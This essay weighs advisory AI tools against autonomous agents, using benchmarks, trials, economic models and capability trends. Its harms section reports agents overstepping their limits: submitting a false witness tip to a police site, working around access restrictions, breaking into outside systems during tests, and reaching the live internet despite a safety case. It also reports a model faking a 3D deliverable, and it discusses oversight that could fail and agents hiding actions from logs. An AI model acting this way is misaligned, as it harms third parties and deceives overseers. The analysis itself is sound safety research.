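Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers outsiders three figures to follow: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outside evaluators working inside the company would check these figures. The oversight figure is directly relevant to whether people still control what agents do, but it covers only Anthropic's own systems.

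An early attempt at such checking had mixed results. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. Verification is supposed to make competition less dangerous, but competition also limits what a company will let inspectors reveal. A government inspector could see the material without publishing it, but rival companies and foreign governments would have to trust that inspector.

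Companies sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures would show competitors where the company stood. Anthropic published its own figures within two weeks. This shows that rivals can share measurements without a treaty, although neither company gave up anything it was building.

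In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to control the pace of AI development before long, perhaps after an accident, and to use a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one. The detailed work so far is about how to slow the few companies that train the largest models. An agreement to keep AI a tool would also need a way to check what millions of people do with the models they already have.

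## How much usefulness is lost when AI only advises

Aguirre believes that AI kept as a tool could still provide nearly everything people want from it. Branwen expects much less, because people want tasks finished, and with a tool they still have to do that themselves. Each is right about some kinds of work. A weather forecast is useful as soon as someone reads it, but a person who gets good advice on animating an advertisement still has to do nearly all of the animation.

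### Where the answer is most of the value

In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the three-day hurricane forecasts of Google DeepMind's WeatherNext model were on average as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) equates the extra day with about a decade of ordinary progress. The model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the weather up to 15 days ahead in less than a minute. It is fast enough to produce 1,000 different forecasts for each storm, up from 50 in 2025, which makes rare events less likely to be missed. If a storm has a 1% chance of suddenly strengthening, and the forecasts reflect that chance correctly, there is a 60% chance that none of 50 forecasts will show it, but less than a one in 20,000 chance that none of 1,000 will.

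In 2025 DeepMind's model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes a more recent example, Hurricane Isaias, which reached land in October 2026. Conventional models first predicted landfall in south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

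The model only makes the forecast. The center issues the warnings, officials order evacuations and people leave their homes. Letting the model order the evacuations would add little, because the extra day of warning comes from the forecast.

Forecasters adjust the model's forecasts, and by the usual measure they make them worse. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026, the model beat the center's official storm-track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. Part of that gap is deliberate, because the center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts consistent. A model's forecast can change sharply from one run to the next, as DeepMind's did at first for Hurricane Lowell. Forecasters change theirs gradually, because officials can't easily plan an evacuation around a forecast that moves every six hours. Average error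 doesn't measure whether this consistency is worth the lost accuracy.

Protein-structure prediction is similar, except that more work remains after the AI gives its answer. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as experiments had determined. Each prediction comes with confidence scores, so researchers can see which parts to test. Developing a medicine from a structure still takes laboratory work and clinical trials. An agent that ran the laboratory might shorten some of that work, but not the trials.

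Some mathematical answers are hard to find but easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture held that if polynomial formulas map a space to itself, and the map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then polynomial formulas can also reverse the map. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. To verify such a counterexample, a mathematician only has to calculate the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that this one was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

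Other mathematical results need an agent to produce them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it in a language a computer can check. In such work, an agent writes part of the proof, runs the checker, repairs whatever fails and continues. The user still receives only a text. Agents could still do this work under a rule that kept them inside closed computers, but not under one that banned them altogether.

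### Work that someone has to carry out

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 whole projects that clients would otherwise pay a freelancer to do. Most of the projects came from professionals on the freelance website Upwork. They include architecture, game development, product design, video and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and charged a median of $200.

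An agent receives the brief and the files and has to return finished work. Three evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority considers the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Evaluators agreed about 94% of the time.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
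|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The early agents often failed in basic ways. About 18% of their deliverables had corrupt or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Thirteen months later, the best agent completed two in five projects, although Anthropic reports only about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

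Better models account for only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers the July results, for which agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each draft, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out.

The same results show why time horizons from software engineering are a poor guide to other work. Agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken professionals longer. They finished some long projects in coding and digital art within minutes, but could not do some short ones, such as transcribing music.

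Even an unreliable agent can save work if people can check its results cheaply. Suppose a client lets an agent try first, checks the result and does the whole project by hand if the agent has failed. The expected human time is

c + (1 − q) × t,

where c is the time needed to check, q the agent's success rate and t the time the project takes by hand. The index's evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average. For a project of 11.5 hours, a success rate of 2.5% therefore saves less than 1% of the human time, 15.8% saves about 14%, and 41.3% saves about 40%. A real client would probably save less, because the evaluators could compare the agent's work with a finished professional version.

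Running the agent may also be expensive. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full budget, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average professional price of $633. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same budget would come to about $363 per acceptable result.

AI could not yet take over the checking either. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modelled in 3D, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice.

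Mazeika and colleagues did not test freelancers who used AI advice, so we can't tell from the index exactly how much value is lost when AI only advises. But a tool that only advised on an advertisement would save the client little more than planning time. Requiring a person to approve the finished video would add minutes, but most of the benefit would be lost if a person had to carry out every step.

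Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than whole jobs. The index leaves out work that involves teamwork or conversation with a client, so Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores would not mean AI could do entire professions. Epoch AI, the research institute where they work, later tested models on its own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a further test of six models, including Fable 5.2, in which none met the institute's standard for employees. Work below that standard may still give an employee a useful draft, so a model can be valuable as a tool well before it can replace the person using it.

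### Experiments with people, AI and both together

The value of advice depends on what people do with it, and the most informative experiments compare people alone, AI alone and people with AI. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

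In one of those experiments, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When the task was to identify bird species, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors found that across the experiments, people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task, but usually did better than people alone when people were better at it. One likely reason is that people who know a subject well can tell when the AI is wrong.

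Most of these experiments concerned decisions, such as classifying an image. The results looked better when people created something, such as a text, but far fewer experiments tested this. The AI systems were also much weaker than today's.

Later trials with language models show how much the results depend on the user. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and were asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, and did no better than people who used their usual sources, such as a search engine. Users often left out important details, and some ignored a correct suggestion.

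Most of the models' ability was therefore lost before anyone had to act. Letting the AI book an appointment would not have solved the problem, because the AI would still have needed the same details from the patient. The trial used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may ask better questions.

AI that only advises loses less of its usefulness when the user is an expert. In a trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) tested 92 doctors on how to treat patients. Access to GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by 6.5 percentage points, to about the level of GPT-4 alone, but those who used it spent about two minutes longer on each case.

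AI can also save experts time by showing them where to look. Sweden's MASAI trial, which published its main results in 2026, studied breast screening in more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each scan, but in the trial an AI system estimated each scan's risk, and only the riskiest went to two readers. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, and cancers diagnosed between screenings did not increase. A radiologist still read every scan, and the saving came from giving the AI limited authority to decide which ones needed a second reader.

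### Assistance, replacement and economic growth

Estimates of how much AI will add to economic growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to tens of percentage points. The economist Daron Acemoglu reached the low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving per task.

AI could do or help with about 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, and companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. That makes 4.6% of all tasks. AI would reduce the labour cost of each by about 27%. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so the total cost would fall by 14.4%. The gain in productivity is then

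0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

or 0.66% over the whole decade. The figure of 27% is an average from experiments in which people used AI to help them write or answer customers. In effect, Acemoglu's calculation values AI as a tool.

The estimate predates capable agents, and its figures for the share of tasks affected and the saving on each now look low. But raising the share alone doesn't make growth explosive. If AI gave the same saving on half of all tasks, productivity would rise by 7.2% in ten years, which is less than 1% a year.

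Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, instead assumes that AI can take over more and more tasks as computing power grows and methods improve, until it does nearly all of them. Part of the extra output pays for more computers and research, which allow AI to automate further tasks. In scenarios where AI replaces nearly all labour, output grows by tens of per cent a year.

The gap depends mainly on whether production still needs people. In a common textbook formula, output is

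Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6,

where K is the stock of machines and buildings and L is labour. If K doubles while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 32%, because the new machines have to share the old workforce. If AI can do the workers' jobs, a society can double L as well by building more computers and robots, and output doubles.

Growth can then feed on itself. Suppose each dollar of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, society reinvests half of it, and 5% of the machines wear out. The economy grows by

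0.5 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.15,

or 15% a year, for as long as energy and materials allow.

An economy that used AI only as a tool could not grow in this way, however good the advice, because people would have to carry out every action. If people had to do a tenth of all work, Amdahl's law would limit the increase in output per worker to a factor of ten. That would still be almost as large as the rise in average world income since the early nineteenth century, but growth would slow again as the remaining human work became the limit. Replacing people could raise growth much further, although somebody would have to decide who owns the machines, and the slow institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would delay the change.

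Early evidence suggests that agents affect employment more than other uses of AI do. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) used the full text of 34.8 million American job advertisements and usage data for more than 400 AI models. A company counted as more exposed to agents if its share price tended to move with weekly agent use. Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months. The figure was 4.73% after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent. The difference was concentrated in junior jobs. Exposure to AI use in general had no significant effect once the analysis took agents into account.

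This supports the view that tools would change the labour market less. But share prices are an indirect measure of how a company uses AI, and the usage data cover only about 2% of the world total. A fall in advertisements also doesn't show that the companies produced more. Some AI-related work on Upwork is growing, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found that these projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI has an interest in this result because it sells the technology, but the finding shows that clients also pay people to work with AI.

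### Checking, carrying out and speed

How much usefulness a tool loses depends on how long it takes to check the AI's work, how long it takes to carry out, and how soon somebody needs the result. Suppose a task takes a person t hours without AI. With a tool, the person spends c hours checking the answer and e hours carrying it out. With an agent, the person only checks the finished work, which for simplicity also takes c hours. The tool saves t − c − e hours and the agent saves t − c, so the share of the saving that the tool loses is

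e / (t − c).

For example, an engineer might need ten hours to find the fault in a machine and half an hour to replace the broken part. If an AI finds the fault and the engineer checks its diagnosis in half an hour, the tool saves only 5% less time than an agent with a robot arm that needs the same check. Advice helps much less with an animated advertisement. If it shortens an 11.5-hour project to ten hours of drawing and editing, and checking takes 11 minutes in either case, the tool saves about 88% less time than an agent would.

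If checking the work takes nearly as long as doing it, neither a tool nor an agent saves much time. An agent then has an advantage only if people stop checking its work. Skipping the check may be reasonable for a draft that someone can easily replace, but not for a bridge's structural calculations. Quick tests, such as running a formal proof through a proof checker, make both tools and agents more useful.

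The formula leaves out the harm caused by delay. A forecaster who spends an hour on a five-day hurricane forecast uses less than 1% of the warning time, but a bank may have only seconds to stop a payment from a stolen card. If an employee takes five minutes to approve the AI's recommendation to block the payment, the money is gone, even though the recommendation was correct and would have taken one click to carry out.

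## Whether AI that only advises does less harm

An employee who has to approve each decision to block a payment may notice that the AI has picked the wrong customer. Supporters of tool AI accept slower decisions to get these corrections. How much they gain depends on how often a person can notice the mistake.

### Agents on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites. Claude ran commands on another organisation's server, submitted a sensitive form, obtained data that a site had restricted and got around limits on its own web access. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company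 classed most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This fits Soares's account of a system that keeps steering past obstacles, although the obstacles here included rules.

In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form as if it were a witness, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) notes that it left the name and contact fields blank. A filter marked the tip as spam, so detectives never received it.

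Anthropic found the tip only on 28 September, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to the date in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

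In each of four earlier and more serious incidents, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one case a software package ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* reports that OpenAI's agents hacked four organisations besides Hugging Face.

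On 20 September another OpenAI agent reached the live internet during a training task that should have used only a stored copy of the web. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company admitting that it had assumed in its safety case that this couldn't happen. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training now runs offline. The Chinese financial news report *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, from 华尔街见闻, says OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

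OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warned in July that the persistence that lets a model solve hard problems also gives it more chances to do something unwanted. When staff used such a model internally, they saw new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed.

If people had carried out every step, these incidents would probably not have happened; the false tip, for example, would have stayed a draft on a tester's screen.

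Agents that follow instructions can also do harm if criminals give the instructions. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to a CyberScoop article that month. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. A chatbot could have explained the same methods, but the attackers would have had to carry them out themselves.

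### People who trust a wrong answer

A chatbot can do harm without being able to act. On 14 October 2026, eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. These are allegations, and it is hard to prove that a conversation contributed to a death that might have happened anyway.

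If the allegations are true, leaving every action to the user did not protect them, because the conversation had distorted the judgement they needed to reject the advice.

Chatbots also give wrong answers to ordinary questions. Before the American midterm elections in November, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on voting logistics. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit reports comparable results on the regular website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

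If a chatbot's error rate is 14% and its errors are independent, a voter who asks three questions has a 36% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The voter could usually find the right answer on an official website, but would have to doubt the chatbot before looking there. Nobody knows how many people have lost a vote because of a chatbot's wrong answer.

The deadliest case comes from the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled military system made by the company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. In September,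 Outlook India reported that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

If that is right, the arrangement already met the usual demand for human control. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many officers can work at once, so we can't tell from that figure how long anyone spent on the school. Even a careful officer would have found nothing wrong if the only information available for checking the target was equally out of date.

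### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice unchecked. Researchers measure it by planting errors in the advice and counting how many people follow them.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how errors in ChatGPT's advice affected the diagnoses of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. Each then diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, along with any ordinary medical source. Half the doctors received correct recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after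 statistical adjustment. The trial was small, but these doctors had more preparation than most people who consult a chatbot.

Experience helps, but not enough to make the advice safe. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans on a standard scale of suspicion. They believed an AI system had suggested a rating for each scan, and the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong.

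| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

If a system acting on its own made ten such mistakes, all ten would take effect. If it only advised, these figures suggest that the least experienced radiologists would stop two of them and the most experienced four or five. Some of the scans may have been hard to rate even without the system's suggestion, so the bad advice didn't necessarily cause every error.

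Comparisons with unaided people isolate the effect of the advice. In 2012, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed studies of automation bias, mostly from medicine. When they pooled the suitable experiments, people given wrong advice by a computer were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people given no advice.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied a military version of the problem in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with suggestions from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to trained officers.

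People also overlook problems when a machine fails to warn them. In a flight simulation study that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students whose monitoring program failed to mention certain events responded correctly to only 59% of them, compared with 97% for students who had the same instrument information but no program. In a second experiment, students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. This gives some support to liability rules, if the liable person has time to check.

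### Speed, scale, detection and responsibility

An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone sees it. The software package that ran on 15 systems in an hour left little time to intervene, and the false tip left none. Advice normally leaves people time to reconsider before they act, but a military campaign can cut that time to minutes. Extra time also does little to prevent harms that build up slowly. A user who becomes deluded over weeks of conversation has plenty of time to reconsider, but spends it talking to the chatbot.

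AI advice currently reaches more people than AI agents do. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million of the 800 million it had then, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT did not necessarily make any of them worse, and it may have helped many. But if it had handled even 1% of those conversations badly, it would have failed 12,000 people in a week. An agent can affect only the systems it can reach, although one error in a widely used agent could recur across thousands of companies.

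Harm from agents is easier to trace, at least for the company that runs them. An agent's log records the command it ran or the form it sent, and Anthropic could search its logs for similar cases. Outsiders have a much harder time. The Philadelphia tip was in the site's records, but the police didn't know where it came from until Anthropic told them. When an AI only advises, the company has the conversation but usually can't see what the user did next. A voter who missed a deadline because of a chatbot's answer may never make the connection either.

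Responsibility for the false tip is fairly clear, because Anthropic ran both the model and the test. In the earlier incidents it was shared, because an outside partner had built the tests. Responsibility is divided further when AI only advises. After Minab, blame could fall on the officer who approved the target, the people who kept the intelligence, the commanders who set the pace or the companies that supplied the software. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in such a position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A human decision-maker can therefore shield a developer from liability without making the decision any safer.

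### Why incident counts give no rate

To find out whether tools are safer than agents, researchers would need to compare

rate of harm = number of harmful events / number of opportunities for harm.

Neither number is known for either kind of system, and the published rates for agents vary widely with the choice of denominator. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs, or about 16 per 100 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four serious incidents, or less than one per 100 million.

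The institute counted every unauthorised action in a small set of tests with live internet access. Anthropic counted only the most serious incidents, and the transcripts it searched included huge numbers of tasks in which Claude had no internet access. Neither figure measures the risk to a customer who uses an agent at work. In the tests behind the four incidents, the models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products.

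The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and missed a fourth because Anthropic had overlooked a set of tests with internet access. The search of 481 million found no others as serious, but the October report then added milder ones. A rising count may therefore mean that agents are behaving worse, that more people use them or that companies are searching more thoroughly.

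It is hard to tell whether chatbots cause the harms attributed to them. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, so a high number of suicides among users would not by itself show that the chatbot made suicide more likely. A list of lawsuits also leaves out anyone whom a chatbot persuaded to call a doctor. Both counts ignore severity, since one outdated answer about voting and one bombed school would each add one to the total.

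A fair test would give the same model the same tasks and randomly assign whether it acts or only advises. The closest evidence comes from the Singapore Consensus, which reports that models often comply with harmful requests more readily as agents than as chatbots. This suggests that turning a model into an agent adds some risk, but the evidence covers only misuse and doesn't show how much harm results.

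### Whether the record applies to far more capable systems

None of these incidents was a catastrophe on the scale that Yudkowsky or Bengio fears. That is weak evidence about the future, even on generous assumptions. If a kind of disaster has not happened in n independent uses, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its probability per use is below about

3 / n.

After a billion uses without a disaster, the upper limit on the chance of disaster per use is three in a billion. If people then used the system a billion times a day, up to three disasters a day would still be consistent with the record. The calculation also assumes that future systems resemble past ones, and a system far more capable than people would not resemble them.

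The incidents are more useful as examples of how safeguards fail. OpenAI's safety case relied on an assumption about what its model could reach, and the model found the exception. A more capable agent would probably find more exceptions, and it might also learn to keep its actions out of the logs. Investigators could then lose the ability to trace what an agent did, which is the main advantage of today's agents.

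Human review of advice would get weaker too. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people monitored an automatic system while doing other tasks in a flight simulator. They caught 82% of its failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. People would have little reason to keep checking an adviser that had been right for years. The radiologists could at least compare a suggested rating with the scan, but nobody could check a plan beyond human understanding that way. If the adviser also chose its words to win approval, review might only add delay, which is partly why LawZero wants a separate predictor to judge proposed actions.

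However capable an AI adviser became, nothing further would happen once people stopped following its advice. An agent, by contrast, may already have sent messages, moved money or started other programs that continue without it. The adviser's advantage is greatest if people notice a problem while they can still manage without its advice.

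## Whether AI progress is levelling off

If AI had stopped improving in early 2024, companies would have had little reason to let it act alone, because the best models could finish only very short software tasks. The later progress stops, the more capable the agents already in use will be. So whether AI could still end up as a tool depends on how soon progress stops.

### From four minutes to a working week

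The Government Office for Science cites METR's measurements, which show the 50% time horizon rising from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a roughly 180-fold increase in 23 months, so the horizon doubled about every three months.

The OECD's scenario for stalled progress allowed for a time horizon of only four hours in 2030. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) already put Claude Opus 4.5 at five hours and 20 minutes in January.

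The latest figure comes from a 20 November 2026 update to METR's results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's account that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks of about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that is ten times the OECD's figure. Even if progress levelled off today, AI would already be more than a tool, at least in software.

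The figures of 12 hours in February and 40 in November come from different sets of tasks, and the earlier one was very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Together the figures would imply a doubling time of about five months, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown.

### What the horizon measures

METR runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, but its measurements are weakest for long tasks. In January, 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the rest.

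The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised its task collection in January, its estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes for one version of GPT-4. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, mostly because the tasks had changed.

Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rise since March 2024 was in the easier range, but the rise from 30 minutes to 12 hours was in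 the harder one.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested what happens if the human times are wrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon might then really be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92, though even 17 hours is far above the OECD's four.

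Finding out whether progress has stopped is also becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If nobody pays for harder tests, scores will level off even if AI keeps improving. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that no measure of AI has units of equal size, as a thermometer does, so a straight or flattening line on a chart can't by itself prove that progress is steady or has stalled.

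### Earlier predictions of a plateau

In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had plateaued. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, took this as confirmation that the models had reached diminishing returns.

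Sutskever's claim was narrower than Marcus's, and it held up better. OpenAI released the large model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored below OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Reinforcement learning kept overall progress going. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* records that the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025. Pre-training recovered in 2026, when OpenAI's prediction loss began to fall several times faster.

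GPT-5 brought a second round of doubts in August 2025. Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker*, "What if A.I. doesn't get much better than this?" Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, was more moderate. Greenblatt had thought horizons might reach eight hours by then, and GPT-5 reached only about two. But the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress had sped up somewhat without a very large jump. Six months later the longest measured horizon was 12 hours.

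*METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicted more specifically that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing and so could no longer expand faster than the budget. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 3.6 months, the rate that Faisal reports for November. So there is no clear sign of the slowdown yet, but the prediction could still come true in 2027.

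Forecasters have generally underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

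In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. But the forecasts that Epoch AI collected for 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. This record is a reason to doubt confident claims that a plateau is near, but it doesn't show how long the trend will last.

### Simple questions and open-ended work

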